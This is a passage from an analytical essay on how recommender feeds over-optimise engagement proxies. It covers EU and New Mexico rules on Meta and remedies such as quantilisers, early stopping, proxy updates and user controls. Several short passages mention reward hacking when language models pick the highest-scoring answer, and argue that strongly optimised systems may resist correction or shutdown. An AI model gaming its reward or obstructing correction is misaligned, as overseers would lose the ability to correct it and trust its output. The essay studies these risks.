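People can often get round a limit. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but small anonymous sites are hard to fine. The requests to app stores and search engines may achieve more, because those companies are few and easy to find, and many users reach the tools through them.

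The New Mexico limits depend on knowing who is under 18, and teenagers lie about their age. Federal children's privacy law restricted the checks Biedscheid could order, and he called the measures he adopted "far from ideal or sufficient". Before the ruling, Meta had also objected that separate apps for one state would make no economic or engineering sense, as Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* reports.

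Teenagers can also switch to another app. Meta has an interest in saying so, but Allcott and colleagues' experiment supports the point, since adults who left Instagram did not measurably reduce their total time on phone apps. The August settlement tries to address this switching. Of the roughly $18 billion that Meta may have to pay, it will owe about $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit tightens to one hour per app.

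### Limits that become targets

A system that maximises engagement under a cap on harm is not rewarded for keeping harm below the cap. If the cap in the three-ranking example were 3 instead of 2, a system that could mix rankings would show A a third of the time, raising average harm from 2 to 3. A designer who sets a limit as a last resort may find that the system regularly causes as much harm as the limit allows.

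Fines can turn a legal limit back into a price. A company that cares only about profit will compare what it gains from breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 10%, a fine of 7% of turnover has an expected cost of 0.7% of turnover. Regulators can respond with larger fines or better detection. The amounts can be large even for Meta. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay that sum in October, in a separate case about privacy and content moderation. With a court order, a judge can also increase the pressure on a company that keeps disobeying.

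Numerical requirements also create new proxies. Biedscheid ordered Meta to report the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material, and to improve that rate by at least 5% within five years. If the requirement means 5% of the starting rate, a company that detects 60% today need only reach 63%. Nobody knows the true rate, because the images that every search has missed can't be counted. Meta could meet the target by finding more of the hidden material, by starting from a cautious estimate, or by concentrating on the kinds of image easiest to find.

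## Weaker optimisation, repeated correction and user control

Welfare terms and constraints cover only harms that someone has thought of. Adding well-being to the four-attribute feed's objective did not protect diversity, and a cap on teenagers' hours does not protect their parents. If no list of terms and limits will ever be complete, a system's safety has to depend partly on how hard it optimises and who can correct it.

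### Freezing what the proxy omits

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding every omitted attribute at its current level while the system optimises the rest. If the proxy gives the included attributes the same value as true utility does, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

How much this remedy achieves depends on how much of the budget is unused. The example feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses the whole budget of 100. If diversity and well-being are frozen at 7, the sum of revenue and quality cannot rise, so the remedy prevents improvement as well as harm. If diversity and well-being had started at 5, the feed would be using only 52. Revenue and quality could then each rise to 5, taking true utility from 12 to 20.

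This is difficult because the system must avoid affecting things nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising any large change to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably. The approach is especially unsuited to a feed, because almost any change to the ranking alters what people see and so affects diversity.

### Updating the proxy

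Their other remedy lets the designer inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system can behave in any way that raises its score. It might wreck diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first inspection, so the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which never changes the world more than its gain in the proxy requires.

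The designer picks attributes for the proxy by their *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = utility from a small increase ÷ resources the increase uses

In the example feed, a small increase in an attribute at level s adds one unit of utility for every 2s units of resources, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Revenue and quality are therefore the right initial proxy.

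By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, then near the current state, anything an efficient system does to raise the proxy also raises true utility, because the system is moving resources from things people currently value less, per unit of resources, to things they value more. The guarantee is local because sensitivities change as the system moves. A designer who keeps checking can take the feed to 5 on every attribute, where all four sensitivities are 0.1 and true utility is at its maximum of 20. If the designer doesn't check again until the feed has reached (7, 7, 1, 1), true utility will be back at 16.

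The guarantee of repeated improvement needs several assumptions:

- The designer knows the sensitivities, and those of the included attributes are strictly higher than the rest.
- The system is efficient, and moves slowly enough for the designer to change the proxy in time.
- The system does not obstruct changes to the proxy or attempts to switch it off.
- Utility and costs change smoothly, without increasing returns to an attribute or falling costs as it grows.

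Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best reachable state. In the example, the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then do the same with well-being and quality. True utility would rise from 16 to 18 and then to 20.

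But this procedure adds well-being to the proxy, and the designer left it out because it was hard to measure. Neth objects that updating the proxy requires the same measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. Over time, any attribute might need to be added. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing how much each attribute contributes to true utility, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

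Neth's weaker proposal, "chill optimization", requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops if things get worse, and tries to build a better proxy. This may never reach the best state, and things may get worse from the first step, but the decline does not continue unchecked.

OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but that harm was unusually easy to notice. When Facebook removed quality terms from some users' rankings, a designer watching for a decline in activity would have seen an improvement first. Neth adds that it may be hard to tell whether the system caused a decline. If teenagers' mood drops in a year when their schools also close, either stopping or continuing the feed's optimisation could be a mistake.

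### Choosing at random from the good options

Optimising less thoroughly from the start does not require anyone to notice the damage. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantiliser*, which ranks ordinary options by the proxy and picks one at random from the best fraction q. The ordinary options might be the actions a person doing the same job would take, weighted by how often they would take them.

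Suppose a feed has 1,000 ordinary posts to choose from. One would do the reader 500 units of harm and the rest none, but nobody knows which one is harmful. In the worst case, it is the post with the highest predicted engagement. Suppose also that predicted engagement follows a bell curve. The table gives it in standard deviations above the average post.

| How the feed chooses | Predicted engagement | Chance of the harmful post | Expected harm |
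|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1% | 5 |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.64 | 10% | 50 |
| Always the top post | 3.24 | 100% | 500 |

Choosing from the top 10% secures over half the possible gain in engagement with a hundredth of the harm. The bound on harm applies beyond this example. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains that a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected harm of choosing an ordinary option at random, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if nobody has measured or identified the harm, which is an advantage over welfare terms and constraints.

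In exchange for the bound on harm, the feed gives up some engagement and any unusual option that would have been far better for everyone. The bound is also relative to the harm that ordinary options cause, so it offers little protection if those options are already harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted set of options would come from. If a platform used the posts its engagement-based feed already shows, a limit of ten times the usual harm could still allow a great deal of harm.

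Repeated choices weaken the protection too. A feed that quantilises each post separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular run of six posts up to a million times as likely as random choice would. This matters for harms from binges, where no single post does much damage. A designer could quantilise whole sessions instead, but would need a trusted set of sessions to draw on.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) identified another condition: there must be a limit on how good the unmeasured effects can be. Without one, a wonderful option could offset a terrible one, making the ordinary options look harmless on average, and the quantiliser might favour the terrible one. Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple simulations with flawed proxies, including one in which a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The quantilisers achieved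 better true scores than full optimisers in all three. They clearly outperformed a system that only imitated the human demonstrations in just one simulation, the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, so the proxy contributed nothing useful there.

Developers of language models face the same choice when they generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. As the number of answers grows, true quality typically rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Choosing an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, reduces the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this approach on models that control robots, with 75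 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised that figure by eight or nine percentage points. Settings that only slightly favoured higher scores lost most of that gain, and no setting was best for every kind of error.

### Stopping early

A developer can also limit optimisation by ending training before the proxy reaches its maximum. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a many-sided shape. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in a particular direction. If the angle between these directions is less than 90°, training from inside the shape improves both at first. When training reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that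 side, which may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is at most 30°. Any move within 60° of the proxy's direction is then safe, because it is at most 90° from the true direction. Since the cosine of 60° is one half, the rule is to stop once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate per unit of change in behaviour.

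Karwowski and colleagues tried this in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. But the rule guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle, so it often stops when continuing would have increased the actual one. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment's type and size.

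The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their environments, so it does not indicate how often real feeds go wrong. The rule also requires an upper limit on the proxy's error, and if the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, early stopping can do as badly as full optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expert judgments. This is more practical than measuring welfare for every decision, but it fails if the experts overlook the same things that the proxy leaves out.

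### A limit for general-purpose systems

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Its premises are that no objective fully captures what developers want, and that finite data and imperfect training always leave a gap between the objective and what the model learns. Strong optimisation widens these gaps. It also favours systems that keep themselves running and resist correction, since a system scores nothing once it is switched off. Past some point, people could no longer reverse the damage. Because nobody can locate that point beforehand, developers should stop well short of it, either by ending training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

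Neth's approach of stopping when things get worse works for a feed that its owners can roll back, but not for a system that can prevent them from doing so. The argument is strongest for systems of the second kind. However, without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can say how high a limit on optimisation can safely be set. A limit low enough to be certainly safe might rule out most of the benefits, and a higher one would be a guess. The premise about resisting correction is also more speculative than the premises about imperfect objectives.

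A more practical objection is that competitors will not accept a limit. A developer that stops early may lose customers to one that carries on, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. This is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, but not against a rule that binds them all. Part of Meta's settlement with the American states works this way, since its daily limit for teenagers tightens only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits. But hours of use are much easier to verify than optimisation pressure. A regulator could cap the computing power used in training, but better methods get more optimisation out of the same amount.

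### What users can control

Users notice things that companies don't record, such as having meant to phone a sister. If they can change the system, they can correct for an omitted attribute without anyone having to define it. Most existing tools only let them remove content from what the platform serves, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). But on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, users can use tools such as Skyfeed and Graze to create and share rankers based on topics, keywords, authors or emotional tone.

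In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built an adjustable ranker for Bluesky, tried it with seven people, and then had ten people compare three versions with increasingly rich controls. Participants used broad settings to steer the feed, reactions to posts to refine it, and filters to remove content. The richer versions did not necessarily feel like more work. Being able to check what a setting had done and undo mistakes mattered more. The study is very small, and its volunteers were probably more patient with settings than most people.

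European law requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling, but platforms can make it inconvenient to use. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to such feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. Xnet, a digital rights group, warns Instagram users that they must select the chronological feed again every time they open the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, holding that a choice that does not persist defeats the law's purpose of giving users "genuine autonomy". Dutch users can now make a lasting choice, although Meta has appealed.

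A feed may still optimise for engagement after a user switches personalisation off. Xnet explains that TikTok's alternative is a feed of popular content, which selects for what engages everyone else. A chronological feed avoids that, but participants in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose. Switching off the algorithm may also leave some of its effects in place, since users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X still followed the accounts it had led them to.

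Reliable public figures on how many people use official controls are hard to find. Many people seem to steer their feeds in other ways. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described lingering on posts they wanted more of, or talking about a topic in the hope that the app was listening. Twelve participants had left a platform, at least for a while, when its recommendations became repetitive or irrelevant. One had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, found his feed full of AI content, and stayed away until there was less of it. Participants seldom opened the page showing only accounts they followed, because those posts already appeared in the main feed.

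### Users acting together

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided engaging, to influence what other people see. Activists have organised such efforts on a large scale to promote authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that can learn only the strongest patterns in people's tastes. If most users like popular books and a few like niche ones, it may miss the smaller pattern and recommend popular books to everyone. Users in the majority can help by engaging with a niche book more than they want to. They must engage enough for the recommender to learn the pattern, but not so much that it mistakes them for niche readers. Within that range, some people get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

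The researchers then trained a recommender on data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They simulated a campaign in which 80% of the users who mainly liked the most popular books also promoted ten niche ones. Recommendations improved considerably for the readers the campaign targeted, with very little effect on overall accuracy. However, few real campaigns could recruit 80% of any group, and people with worse motives can use the same technique to suppress a book. The campaign also raises engagement, so the platform profits from what its users intend as a protest and has little reason to fix the problem itself.

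### Consent or extra work

A lasting off switch lets users withdraw, which is one of the requirements of valid consent. Choosing a ranker can come close to consent if people understand what it does, which is why the ability to check results mattered so much in Goyal and colleagues' study. But most people never chose the default feed, and leaving a setting alone is at best acquiescence. Users whose tastes the feed has already changed may also choose more of what it already shows them.

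User controls also create work for users. The European Commission has taken the preliminary view that TikTok's screen-time tools are ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and that its parental controls demand time and skill from parents. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on the design of Instagram and Facebook in July 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes the argument that parental controls shift responsibility away from platforms. Children, compulsive users and others who most need protection are often the least able to manage the settings.

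The timing of a control also matters. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a midnight reminder that the user can dismiss leaves the decision to the impulsive self, while a limit that the user sets in the morning and cannot lift until the next day leaves it to the reflective self. A platform could offer such limits without deciding what is good for anyone. It could also make the calmer feed the default, so that people who want the other feed have to switch to it.

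User settings do not help a person who appears in an image but does not use the system. A woman whose photograph someone has altered with Grok may have no account and therefore no settings. Even if she has one, hiding the picture from her own feed leaves it in everyone else's. Weaker optimisation would not reliably help her either. A quantiliser that used Grok's output from early January 2026 as its baseline would have gone on producing many sexualised images. Protecting her requires a rule that applies before anyone makes the image, whatever the user has chosen.
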